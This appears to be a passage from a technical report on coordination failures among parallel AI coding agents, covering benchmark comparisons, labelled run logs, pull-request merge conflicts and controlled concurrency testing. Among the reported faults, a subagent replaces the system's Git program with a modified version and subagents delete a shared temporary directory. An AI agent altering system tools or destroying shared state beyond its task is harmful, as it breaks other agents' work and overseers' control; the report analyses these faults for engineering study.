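The researchers ran each combination of product, task and mode only once, so the results for individual tasks are unreliable. Codex solved 71 SWE-bench tasks in each mode, including nine that it solved only in that mode. Li and colleagues take the tasks solved only with subagents as a sign that parallel work expands what an agent can do. However, two runs in the same mode would also differ in which tasks they solved. In Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one model solved 76% of tasks at least once in five identical attempts but only 49% all five times, so its results were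 mixed on about 27% of tasks.

The totals are more reliable. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each setup ten times on 500 SWE-bench tasks, and the standard deviation of the scores was at most 1.8 percentage points. On 100 tasks it would be about 4 points, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs would be just under 6. Drops of 24 and 18 points are much larger than that, if newer models vary by similar amounts.

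Codex's overall gain of 2.3 points is too small for one run to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs.

### More tokens and more time

Runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as runs without them, depending on the product. Codex used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with subagents and 7.7 million without.

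Parallel work was also usually slower. Mean running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code took 17.5 minutes per task without subagents and 27.8 with them. Of the 366 cases in which a product solved a task both with and without subagents, the run with subagents finished first in 102.

Because the runs had time limits, working more slowly could cause an agent to fail. The exception among the 15 combinations was Kimi Code on ProgramBench, where runs in both modes averaged about 40 minutes, the benchmark's time limit. Claude Code averaged 39 minutes there and passed less than 2% of the tests in either mode.

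Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, gave agents up to four hours and let them decide when they were finished. On ten ProgramBench tasks, Claude Code with the newer Opus 5.5 passed 91% of tests alone and 95% with subagents. The model and tasks differed from those used by Li and colleagues, but much of the gap between the two studies' results probably comes from the time limit. A developer who could wait another hour might get a late result where Li and colleagues recorded a failure.

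### Labelling the run records by hand

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read the full logs of the agents' messages, tool calls and results for all 1,062 runs with subagents. They compared each with the same product's run on the same task without subagents. The general taxonomy of multi-agent failures by Cemri and colleagues had no such comparison.

Two annotators first read 50 records and drew up a list of failure patterns. Three annotators then did the main labelling. Two of them read each record independently and chose any patterns that applied. They discussed disagreements, and a senior researcher settled those that remained.

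Their agreement before discussion was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

The annotators therefore reached 77% of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is good for a judgement of this kind, but the figure combines 28 patterns, so agreement on overwrites alone could be higher or lower. They also knew which runs had passed their tests, and this could have made them look harder for faults in the failed ones.

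They found 804 instances of the patterns in 650 runs.

| Category | Instances | Share | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state and merging | 267 | 33.2% | An agent overwrites files meant for delivery (120) |
| Managing subagents after they start | 233 | 29.0% | A subagent stops before it has finished (128) |
| Dividing up the work | 229 | 28.5% | Too many subagents use up the time or resources (154) |
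| Passing on information | 75 | 9.3% | A retry repeats earlier work (25) |

The success rates imply that 650 runs with subagents didn't fully solve their task, which is also the number of labelled runs. The two groups are not identical, because some labelled runs passed every test. A label records a coordination fault whether or not it affected the result.

### Overwrites and a deleted directory

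Of the 267 shared-state instances, 213 were concurrent writes, in which agents changed the same or related files without coordinating. These include the 120 overwrites of files meant for delivery, 42 collisions in a single file, and 26 cases of agents writing in a workspace without isolation. The other 54 instances were environment contamination, in which one agent changed something outside the project's code that another was using.

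One of the overwrites happened while Codex was rebuilding part of the Clipper library in Rust. The main agent wrote and built `test5.rs` and its supporting modules. A subagent later replaced that file and the project's configuration file with versions that organized the code differently. The main agent discovered the change and had to reconcile the two designs, but the finished program passed the official test.

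Li and colleagues don't report whether the subagent had read the main agent's version before replacing it. If it hadn't, this was a lost update. If it had, it might have replaced the file even after the main agent had finished, and the fault would lie in how the main agent assigned the work. A log of every read and write could show which happened.

The deleted directory is a clearer case. Claude Code was rebuilding a program called clog-cli, and two of its subagents, one working on Markdown output and the other on JSON, chose the same temporary directory, `/tmp/t1`, for their test files.

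| Step | Event | Test files in `/tmp/t1` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Markdown subagent deletes and recreates the directory | Markdown |
| 2 | The JSON subagent deletes and recreates the directory | JSON |
| 3 | The Markdown subagent continues its work | JSON |

The Markdown subagent did not detect that it was now using the wrong files. This failure required overlap, because if the subagents had taken turns, each would have created and used its files before the next one started. Giving each subagent its own Git worktree would not have helped, because `/tmp` is outside the repository.

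In another run, a subagent replaced the system's Git program with a modified version, which later commands used. This could also happen to agents that take turns, because the replacement stays in place after the first agent finishes. The category therefore includes faults that don't meet the strict definition of a concurrency failure.

The annotators also put some collisions in other categories. While Kimi Code was building a library called python-fsutil, one subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, and another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". This and similar mismatches caused nine failures in the first combined test run. This mismatch is a semantic conflict as this report uses the term, but the annotators counted it as a problem of passing on information. They also put seven cases of merging after verification in the category of managing subagents,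 although a check is a kind of stale read if another agent's later edit makes it out of date.

### Failures without a collision

Two thirds of the instances, 537 of 804, fell outside the shared-state category. Exhausted budgets and subagents that stopped too early accounted for 282 instances, more than all the shared-state patterns combined.

Kimi Code's attempt to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, shows how a run can fail this way. The main agent wrote the common code and, after 17.5 minutes, assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, each with its own source files. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours, but the whole run was limited to 40 minutes. Two subagents reported back before the deadline stopped the other 18. The main agent never assembled or tested the program, which passed 92 of 440 tests. One missing command was `seq`, because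 its subagent had not written any code.

Claude Code failed on the Clipper task that Codex completed despite an overwrite. When its subagents stalled while designing the program, the main agent restarted them with the same instructions but none of the earlier findings. After four such attempts, the main agent had produced only a configuration file by the deadline.

A lead agent can also finish too soon. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested teams on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, three times each. With minimal instructions, teams scored about 6 points lower when the lead kept working while the other agents ran than when it waited for them. In the records the researchers inspected, the lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before the others had finished. When the researchers told the lead to collect every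 report first, the gap closed.

So Claude Code's 24-point drop on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that race conditions occurred at a rate of 24%. The shared-state labels, which cover at most 267 of 1,062 runs (about 25%), don't give the rate either, because they include overwrites that the main agent repaired and leave out some semantic conflicts.

The differences between products are also evidence against that reading. Concurrent writes made up 62.9% of Codex's labels, compared with 26.5% for all three products together, yet Codex was the only one whose total score didn't fall. Its main agent keeps working after it starts a subagent, and in the median run it started the first one after 4% of the running time, compared with 22% for Claude Code and 26% for Kimi Code. Codex's agents may therefore have had more chances to write to the same files at once, but its main agent was also free to notice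 and repair the damage. For Claude Code, whose score fell the most, 39.8% of the labels were for uneven or excessive delegation. Each product's label percentages are shares of its own labels, so they don't show which product had the most collisions.

Isolating the effect of subagents working simultaneously would require a third kind of run, in which the same subagents received the same assignments but worked one after another, with enough time to finish.

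Recording which agents were writing when something broke also helps narrow down the cause. Lyu, Yin and Zhang did this for long runs in which agents rebuilt solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. The version built with subagents failed 434 tests that the single agent's version passed. Of these, 296 had never passed. The other 138 stopped passing while only the main agent was writing code, so simultaneous writes did not cause them. In one case, the main agent had added an error check that rejected any text followed by a line break, which every import line contains.

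### When subagents helped

Li and colleagues also examined 131 pairs of runs in which subagents improved the result, or saved at least a minute and 20% of the time without lowering the test score. They describe three ways the subagents helped.

In some runs, the main agent delegated work that didn't depend on its own. For example, when Kimi Code built a library called justext, eight subagents prepared files and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm. The run took 468 seconds, compared with 734 without subagents, and both versions passed all the tests.

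In other cases, agents built competing solutions and the main agent combined the best parts. Codex rebuilt a game environment called Halite twice in one run and passed 292 of 391 tests, while its run without subagents produced a program that didn't build. Subagents also checked the main agent's assumptions. In a LoopsBench security task, one found a mathematical requirement that the main agent then used to correct its method. Only the run with subagents passed every check.

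The researchers chose these pairs because the run with subagents had done better, so the cases show how parallel work can help but not how often it does. A second attempt at Halite without subagents might also have produced a working program.

With subagents, the average share of tests passed on the large benchmarks changed by −8.3 points on RepoZero, 0.0 on NL2Repo, +1.2 on ProgramBench and +4.3 on LoopsBench. Average program size increases in the same order, so Li and colleagues associate larger tasks with larger gains. Four benchmarks are weak evidence for a trend, since they differ in much more than size. Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on ProgramBench's easy tasks, but Lyu, Yin and Zhang found larger gains on its hard ones.

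Lyu, Yin and Zhang also tested whether parallel work itself produced the gains. On randomly chosen tasks from two benchmarks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points. They then gave a single agent a short instruction to try out every part of the original program before writing code and to check the results before finishing. This raised its score by 6.7 points and cost about 50% more. Most of the gain from subagents may therefore have come from extra checking, which a single agent can do. A single agent using the newer GPT-6.1 Sol worked about twice as long before stopping. With that model, subagents added only 2.8 points and the instruction added nothing.

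## How often agents' pull requests conflict in practice

The experiments described so far used tasks that researchers chose, so the results can't show how often agents collide in ordinary work. Some evidence comes from GitHub, which hosts most public Git repositories and where coding agents submit their changes as pull requests. A pull request stays open until someone merges or closes it, and GitHub keeps its dates and usually its final code.

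### Merging two requests after the fact

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, used these records to try out merges between requests that developers would normally merge into the main branch one at a time. Their replay has four steps:

1. Find two agent-written requests in the same repository that were open at the same time.
2. Download the last commit of each.
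3. Find the latest commit that both descend from, which serves as the common base.
4. Run Git's three-way merge and record whether it is clean and, if not, which files conflict.

The method needs no agents and usually takes a fraction of a second per pair. Anyone can repeat it as long as the commits still exist.

The data consist of 33,596 pull requests that five agent products made in 2,807 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these requests, 26,691 (79.4%) were open at the same time as another agent-written request. Such overlaps occurred in 1,129 repositories, 40.2% of the total. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both requests came from the same product, such as two runs of Codex.

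The 79.4% measures how often an agent's unmerged work existed alongside another's. The agents weren't necessarily writing at the same moment, because an open request is often finished work waiting for review. The requests are at least 16 months old, and products have since made it easier to start many agents at once.

### Same product, different products

Ten repositories account for 91.4% of all overlapping pairs of pull requests, so Xu and colleagues replayed only one pair per repository. They included all 122 repositories where pull requests from different products overlapped, and 625 others with an overlapping pair from a single product. Git could still attempt to merge 716 of the 747 pairs.

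| Pair | Pairs replayed | Textual conflicts | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different products | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

The two rows describe different repositories and different mixes of products, so they don't show that mixing vendors doubles the risk. In October, the same three researchers backed away from that reading for this reason in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026).

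Sixty repositories had a usable pair of each kind, which allows a like-for-like comparison. Pairs from different products conflicted in 26 of them (43.3%) and pairs from the same product in 17 (28.3%). The same-product rate is well above 19.8%, so projects that use several products seem to have more conflicts anyway. In 15 repositories only the mixed pair conflicted, and in six only the same-product pair did. If mixing made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time (exact McNemar's test, p = 0.078). The approximate formula used earlier for *CooperBench* gives 1.96, at the usual threshold, but the exact test is more reliable because the two pairs differed in only 21 repositories.

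Products also differ in how often their own pull requests conflict with each other. Subramanian and colleagues used those rates to predict that 37.4% of the mixed pairs would conflict if mixing itself had no effect. That prediction accounts for about four fifths of the gap between 19.8% and 41.7%. The remaining difference is five conflicts in 115 pairs. Mixing may still have a real effect, but 60 repositories are too few to establish one.

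Even the 19.8% describes a typical repository better than a typical pair. Among 577,045 overlapping pairs with available lists of changed files, only 7.4% changed any file in common, and a third of those shared only files such as documentation and configuration. Two sets of edits rarely conflict textually unless they share a file, so the agents' own edits would probably conflict in no more than about 7% of randomly chosen pairs. A low rate can still produce several conflicts in a busy project. Twenty open pull requests form 190 pairs, so a conflict rate of 2% would produce about four conflicts.

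### Conflicts inherited from the main branch

The 167 conflicting pairs had conflicts in 1,646 files, 84.4% of them source code. In 57.6% of the reported conflicts, both sides edited the same part of a file. In 26.8%, one side changed a file that the other deleted, and in 15.1%, both created a file with the same name but different contents. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents often disagree about whether a file should exist.

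But in 79 of the 167 pairs (47.3%), the two agents hadn't changed any of the same files. Suppose agent A starts from the main branch on Monday and edits `prices.py`. On Tuesday someone merges a different change to the same lines into main. On Wednesday agent B starts from the new version and edits only `emails.py`. The latest version common to both branches is Monday's, so the replay treats Tuesday's change as B's. Git then reports a conflict in `prices.py`, which B never touched.

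Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild these 79 pairs with only the agents' own changes, applied to the common base. They rebuilt 48, all of which merged cleanly. The other 31 attempts failed for technical reasons, so it is unknown whether those pairs would conflict. Leaving out the 48 lowers the conflict rate in the whole sample from 23% to 17%, and leaving out all 79 lowers it to 12%.

The same mechanism weakens the claim about disagreements. If someone deletes a file from main after A starts but before B does, the replay shows a deletion on B's side. Xu and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound on the friction between requests because they count only textual conflicts, but the rates are too high as a measure of collisions between two agents' own edits.

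These inherited conflicts can still take up someone's time, since A's request may no longer merge into main. Subramanian and colleagues couldn't check how many requests had this problem, because their data don't include the state of main at each moment.

### Conflicts with the main branch

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) measured that problem directly in a larger dataset, *AgenticFlict*, by merging each agent's pull request with its base branch, the branch it was meant to join. Of 107,026 pull requests, 29,609 (27.67%) had a textual conflict. The conflicting change on the base branch could have come from a person, another agent or an earlier run of the same agent, so this isn't a rate of collisions between agents.

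The dataset also leaves out every merged request, because Git doesn't preserve a conflict once someone has resolved it. That left 142,652 of the original 932,791 requests, all of them still open or closed without merging. If all the others merged, and so ended without a conflict, the 27.67% would correspond to about 4% of all requests. The share that conflicted at some point must be higher, since developers or agents may have resolved many conflicts before merging.

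Pull requests in the group with a median of two changed lines conflicted about 10% of the time, compared with nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. The rate was about 15% for GitHub Copilot and 32% for Codex, but the researchers didn't adjust for the size of the requests or how long they had been open. Because the researchers merged open requests with the latest version of the base branch, agents will appear to conflict more in projects that neglect old requests.

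### How often people's work conflicts

Studies of human programmers give a rough baseline, and several also built and tested the merges that Git completed without a conflict. *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2011) repeated historical merges from nine open-source projects, three of which had usable test suites. *Cassandra* (Kasi and Sarma, 2013) did the same for four projects, and *A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects* (Shen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) covered 208. The table gives each outcome as a share of all merges.

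| Study | Merges | Textual conflict | Clean but didn't build | Built but failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brun and colleagues (three projects) | 1,694 | 16% | 1% | 6% |
| Kasi and Sarma | 1,158 | 13% | 9% | 20% |
| Shen and colleagues | 117,218 | 14% | 0.07% | 0.03% |

The rates of textual conflict are similar, but the rates of build and test failure differ enormously, partly because the researchers counted failures differently. The first two studies counted any failure in the merged code, so they could include a test that was already failing on one side. Shen and colleagues counted a failure only if both sides had built or passed on their own. But their percentages underestimate the risk, because the total includes merges in which one side never passed, which couldn't count as failures. Schesch and colleagues kept only merges where both sides passed, and found failures in about 5%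 of clean merges.

Brun and colleagues' paper mistakenly overstates how often clean merges fail. It says that 33% of the 399 merges that Git reported as clean had build or test failures, but its own table shows that 133 of 1,428 clean merges (9%) did. The 399 is the number of conflicts of all kinds, a third of which were build or test failures. The journal version, *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (2013), repeats the error, as do Kasi and Sarma.

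One of the 133 occurred in Voldemort, a storage system. In October 2009 a developer merged two branches, one of which nobody had edited for 48 days. Git combined them without a conflict, although they differed by more than 63,000 lines. A test that had passed on both branches then failed because the merge had made a configuration file invalid.

The 16% for people and the 19.8% for pairs of agents aren't directly comparable, because developers made the human merges at times they chose, while the replay combines pull requests that nobody planned to merge with each other. Brun and colleagues also tested earlier points at which the developers could have merged, and found textual conflicts in 19% of those 292,921 potential merges. This is closer to what a replay measures, but the similarity to the agents' rate may be a coincidence, since one project supplied 61% of the potential merges and the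 rates for individual projects ranged from 9% to 42%.

### Collisions that leave no conflicting request

A replay covers only work that reached a pull request. When a main agent divides a job among subagents and submits the combined result as one request, the replay misses any overwrites that happened among the subagents before submission. It also misses collisions involving work that an agent abandoned. Finding these collisions requires logs of what each agent read and wrote while working.

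The replay also uses each pull request's last commit, so it may miss conflicts that an agent had already fixed by fetching the newer code and repairing its own. It excludes 25 of the 747 sampled pairs because developers had deleted the code of at least one request.

Teams can also avoid conflicts by waiting, which takes longer but leaves no conflicts for a replay to detect. Subramanian and colleagues simulated the delay using the history of 97 repositories. Handling requests one at a time eliminated overlapping edits to the same files but increased the total time by a median of 167%. A scheduler that knew in advance which requests would overlap also eliminated these edits, but increased the time by only 33%. The simulation assumed that every request would take as long as it had originally and that agents wouldn't change their work because of the delay. A low conflict rate can therefore mean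 that agents coordinate well or that they seldom work in parallel.

Git can't detect duplicated work either, unless both agents put it in the same place. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of these pairs changed none of the same files. Similar titles don't prove the tasks were the same, but two agents could solve the same problem in different files, and both solutions could merge cleanly.

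None of the replays of agents' pull requests built the merged code or ran its tests, so they would count a semantic conflict, like the text-cleaning example from Da Silva and colleagues, as a clean merge.

### Textual conflict rates and interference rates

Only pairs that merge cleanly can count as interference, so Xia and colleagues removed pairs whose original patches conflicted before they measured interference in Django's history. Comparing their interference rate of 1 in 834 with the 19.8% textual conflict rate therefore can't show that textual conflicts are hundreds of times more common.

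A project's rate of textual conflicts also doesn't predict its rate of test failures. In Kasi and Sarma's data, Perl had the lowest rate of textual conflicts, 7.6%, but 30.2% of its merges failed their tests. Jenkins, a program for building and testing software, had textual conflicts in 13.5% of merges and test failures in 5.6%.

Many textual conflicts are also easy to resolve. In 65 of the 385 that Shen and colleagues examined, the two sides had edited neighbouring lines rather than the same ones. Subramanian and colleagues studied 1,469 conflicting passages from agents' pull requests that developers had eventually merged. In 76% of them, the final code matched the result of a simple rule: keep the earlier version, keep the later one or keep both. Keeping both, as the union merge in the first version of *CooperBench* did, matched the final code in only 12.8%.

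To measure how often real pull requests interfere, a study would have to run the tests on each request alone and on every pair that merges cleanly. If 20 of 100 pairs had textual conflicts and 5% of the other 80 showed interference, Git would report the 20 conflicts and the tests would reveal four more problems. Those four would be 4% of all pairs but 5% of the clean merges, so the study would also have to state which total it used.

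## Making rare timings happen on purpose

Testing every pair of finished pull requests would still miss failures that depend on when each agent reads and writes. Such a failure can appear in one run and not the next, even with the same agents and tasks. Repeating the run until something breaks is a weak test because there are so many possible timings.

The two agents that updated the counter each had one read and one write, which could interleave in six ways. Two agents with ten shared actions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such agents can interleave in more than 5.5 trillion.

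Most of these orders are harmless, so the useful figure is the share of runs that fail. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 runs all miss it, and it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Runs in Li and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without helpers cost about $10 each on average, so 149 runs of a single pair of tasks would cost about $1,500 at that price.

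The formula also assumes that the timing varies freely from run to run. If agent A always writes after one minute and agent B after five, hundreds of runs on a quiet machine may produce only a few different orders. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, make the same criticism of stress testing, in which engineers run a program under heavy load for days. Noise in the system determines which orders occur, and some may rarely occur at all.

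### A pause of 200 milliseconds

The simplest way to control timing is to insert a delay between two steps where another agent could act. Mikhalev (2026), in *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, did this with Git's index, the list of changes waiting to be committed, which agents in the same directory share. `git add` puts a file on the list, and `git commit` records everything on it.

Mikhalev used two scripts in place of agents. They started at the same moment in a new repository, and each tried to make 20 commits, adding one new file each time. In some runs the scripts committed immediately after adding the file, and in others they waited 200 milliseconds first. Mikhalev then repeated all the runs with a separate worktree for each script. The table shows the results for the shared directory.

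| | No pause | 200 ms pause | No pause, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted commits | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 |
| Commits containing the other script's file | 19 | 333 | 125 |
| Files already in the other script's commit | 18 | 67 | 120 |
| Files in no commit at all | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With separate worktrees, all 2,800 attempts succeeded and no commit contained the other script's file.

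It may seem odd that every commit in the middle column was wrong, since one script might be expected to take both files and leave the other with nothing to commit. But the scripts keep going, and the next file can arrive in time for the wrong commit:

| Step | Event | Files waiting in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Script A adds `a1` | `a1` |
| 2 | Script B adds `b1` | `a1`, `b1` |
| 3 | A commits both files | none |
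| 4 | A adds `a2` | `a2` |
| 5 | B commits `a2` under its own name | none |

The design has several strengths. The scripts committed under different author names, so it was easy to tell which script had made each commit. Each script retried when the other had locked the index, as a careful agent would. Mikhalev also planted each kind of fault beforehand to check that the counting program could find it.

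The 100% rate comes from an artificial setup. Both scripts started together, did nothing but commit, and always paused for the same time, so they stayed nearly synchronized. Suppose two agents each commit once every ten minutes, at random moments, and take five seconds between adding and committing. The other agent would add a file during that gap about 0.8% of the time. An agent that sends both commands in a single tool call leaves a much shorter gap, while one that sends them separately has to generate text in between and may take longer than five seconds.

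Repetition and delays can complement each other, as the four files in no commit illustrate. They represent 0.2% of attempts in the longer run. At that rate, a run of 400 attempts would miss the fault 45% of the time, so the shorter run's result of zero was unsurprising. It is also unclear whether the pause made this fault more or less likely, because a delay can make one bad order common and another rare.

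Separate worktrees also do not prevent every collision inside Git. In *Git worktrees are not an isolation boundary for coding agents*, Chaplinsky (2026) points out that worktrees share the stash, where Git keeps changes that someone has set aside. One agent can therefore restore another agent's unfinished changes into its own directory. Mikhalev's scripts never used the stash, so the experiment could not have revealed this.

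### Trying the orders one by one

A delay works only if the tester has guessed where the problem is. Controlled concurrency testing removes the need to guess by having a program control which part of the system acts next. *REINS* (2026) divides the existing methods into those that go through the possible orders of actions systematically and those that sample them at random.

For agents, the controlling program would sit between the models and their tools. It would hold every tool call, release one, and wait for it to finish before releasing another. After each run, it would go back to the last point where it could have released a different agent's call and release that one instead.

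Two agents with ten actions each can interleave in 184,756 orders, which is too many to try this way. Most of these orders don't need separate runs, because the order of two actions matters only if both touch the same object and at least one changes it. If each agent reads and writes one common file and otherwise works on private files, the orders fall into four groups, which match the counter's four cases: A finishes first, B finishes first, both read before either writes and A writes last, or both read before either writes and B writes last.

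The controller can also limit how often it interrupts an agent that could have continued. With at most two interruptions in total, only 182 of the 184,756 orders remain. One interruption is enough to reproduce the canary failure. The controller lets agent A list the deployments, holds A while agent B copies the bad image, and then lets A repair the deployments on its outdated list.

When testing agents, the tester doesn't know in advance which actions will touch the same object, because the model chooses them during the run. *REINS* instead uses an agent to help test an ordinary program, by suggesting promising orders of operations. It notes that agents have trouble piecing together bugs that span several files.

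### Random priorities with a known chance of success

How a controller randomizes the order of actions also affects how often it triggers a given failure. Suppose a failure occurs only if agent A performs all ten of its actions before agent B's first. A controller that flips a coin before each action to choose which agent goes next has one chance in 1,024 of producing that order, while one that picks an agent at random and lets it finish has one chance in two.

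Burckhardt and colleagues developed this idea into a method called probabilistic concurrency testing. They define a bug's depth as the smallest number of ordering constraints, such as "this action before that one", enough to trigger it. The canary failure has depth 2, with one constraint for each arrow in its precedence graph.

To look for a failure of depth 2 in two agents with 20 actions between them, the method works as follows:

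1. Give one agent, chosen at random, the higher priority.
2. Choose one of the 20 steps at random as the change point.
3. Always let the agent with the higher priority act, unless it is waiting for something the other agent holds.
4. At the change point, move the agent that is acting to the lowest priority, so that the other one takes over.

A failure of depth *d* needs *d* − 1 change points. With *n* agents and *k* steps, each run finds it with a probability of at least

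```
1 / (n × k^(d−1)) = 1 / (2 × 20) = 1/40
```

At that rate, 119 runs give a 95% chance of finding the failure. For depth 3, the guaranteed chance per run drops to 1 in 800, so reaching 95% takes about 2,400 runs.

These are worst cases, and a typical failure is easier to find. Suppose each agent reads the counter in its third action and writes in its eighth. Whichever agent goes first, an update is lost if the change point falls at any of the five positions between its read and its write. The chance of that is 5 in 20, so 11 runs give at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Burckhardt and colleagues also found that real bugs often appeared more frequently than the guaranteed minimum. Their tests found one previously unknown bug each in Mozilla and Internet Explorer.

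Under this method, a concurrency bug is one that appears in some orders of the agents' actions but not all. This definition is broader than the serializability test because it includes failures that can also happen when the agents run one at a time, such as one agent deleting a database before another can back it up. Using the method to find non-serializable failures therefore also requires running the agents one at a time in each order.

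The method also counts actions instead of seconds, so it doesn't account for how long an agent spends generating text between a read and a write. How often the method finds a failure therefore doesn't indicate how often users would encounter that failure.

### Simulating the whole system

Finding a bad order is of limited use if nobody can repeat it. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes a simulator that runs an entire cluster of the distributed database inside one process, which does one thing at a time. The simulator controls the clock, the disks and the network, including when each message arrives. Because nothing depends on the real machine's timing, engineers can repeat a failed run exactly and experiment with it.

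One test arranges records in a ring, each pointing to the next, and runs transactions that rearrange the records but should keep the ring intact. If the ring breaks, the transactions have interfered with each other. Each night the developers run tens of thousands of simulations, which also include faults such as machines shutting down.

A simulator could replace an agent's files, databases and clock in the same way. The language model is harder to control.

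### When the scheduled parts are language models

Setting a model's temperature to zero should remove the deliberate randomness from its output, but the output of hosted models still varies. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding, which can make the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order changes with the number of other requests the server is handling. A model running locally with a fixed random seed, handling one request at a time, repeated its output exactly. Complete simulation is therefore possible with models that fit on the tester's own hardware, though a failure found this way might not occur with a larger hosted model.

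The alternative is to record every response and replay it. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with simply rerunning the system, using 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems doing web tasks. Rerunning from the beginning at temperature zero reproduced the same failure in 68% of attempts. So when a developer changes something and reruns the system, the original failure may disappear about a third of the time even if the change did nothing. The paper's software, SymTrace, instead returned the recorded model responses and tool results up to a chosen point, then let the agents continue live. This reproduced the failure in 81% of attempts.

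Recordings work only if each agent receives the same input as before. Suppose the recording comes from a run in which agent B read that prices were in cents, and the tester wants to see what happens if agent A's change to dollars comes first. B now receives different text, and the recording contains no response to it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says that a replay needs an explicit rule for requests that match nothing in the record. One such rule is to call the live model, but any later difference could then come from either the new order or chance.

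A recording can therefore reproduce one interleaving, but exploring others takes several live runs for each order. The guarantee for random priorities also weakens, because it depends on the program taking the same actions whenever the order is the same. If the model performs the relevant read and write in only 80% of runs, the chance of 1 in 40 falls to 1 in 50. Khan observed this kind of variation in a three-agent system running GPT-4o, where a stale read appeared in only some sessions, depending on the order in which the models called their tools.

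Existing replay tools for agents also have trouble with simultaneous actions. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) can rerun selected parts of a recorded failure with new code, which helps check a repair. But it doesn't record parallel tool calls, and it can miss a change in the order of steps if each step still happens the same number of times. Each of its six test cases has only one agent, with a scripted stand-in for the model.

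### Five agents and five forks

The benchmark *DPBench* (2026) controls the timing of live models by making them all decide at once. It uses the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle about shared resources. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same time, they deadlock, because each holds one fork and waits for another. Coding agents could deadlock in the same way if each locked one file and waited for a file that another had locked.

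In the simultaneous mode, all the agents see the same table and choose an action before learning what the others chose. In the sequential mode, they take turns, and each sees the result of the previous action. Newer models have since surpassed these. The random agent in the table chooses its actions at random.

| Agent | Deadlocks, simultaneous | Deadlocks, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0 of 20 |
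| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23 of 30 (77%) | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 of 30 (90%) | 0 of 30 |
| Random | 4 of 30 (13%) | 0 of 30 |

No model did better than random choice in the simultaneous mode, although GPT-5.2's result was too close to random choice to tell them apart. Five copies of one model, with the same instructions and the same view of the table, tend to make the same choice, whereas random agents seldom all reach for the same side.

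Taking turns eliminated deadlock for most agents, but it doesn't make the runs serial in the database sense. The agents alternate single actions, so each can still pick up one fork before anyone has two. Claude's failed sequential runs timed out without forming a circle of agents that each held one fork. The benchmark still counts them as deadlocked because nobody made progress for a set time. Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini.

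Allowing one round of messages made no clear difference. Gemini deadlocked in 26 of 30 runs instead of 27, and Llama in 28 instead of 23. When Gemini's agents exchanged plans over three rounds before acting, they had no deadlocks in 20 runs. *DPBench* attributes the improvement to the additional rounds, but judging by the prompts, the timing of the messages may also have helped. With one round, each agent sent its message together with its action, too late to affect what its neighbours did in that step.

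A written rule worked just as well. One prompt told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, and Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 runs, though that result is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. Discussion required four to five times as many model calls as the single round of messages, while the rule required none.

In the *DPBench* experiments, both the protocol and the choice of model affected how often agents deadlocked. The protocol had a large effect on Gemini. But under the same simultaneous protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini in 90%, a gap much too large for chance. *DPBench* therefore goes too far when it concludes that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a model deadlocks.

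### An experiment with one controlled pause

The shop example can be a small test with live coding agents. Agent A has to express prices in dollars and update any code that depends on the unit. Agent B has to make shipping free for orders of at least $50. Agent B's change goes in a separate file so that the editing tool doesn't reject the write as a conflict. The final test checks that a $60 order ships free and a $40 order doesn't.

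1. Run A to completion and then B, 25 times, to confirm that the tasks work in this order.
2. Start B alone. When it has read the pricing code and issues its first write, hold that call and save B's history and files.
3. Make two copies of the saved state. In the first, release the write, let B finish and then run A. In the second, run A to completion and then release B's write.
4. Run the final test on both copies. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 25 pairs.

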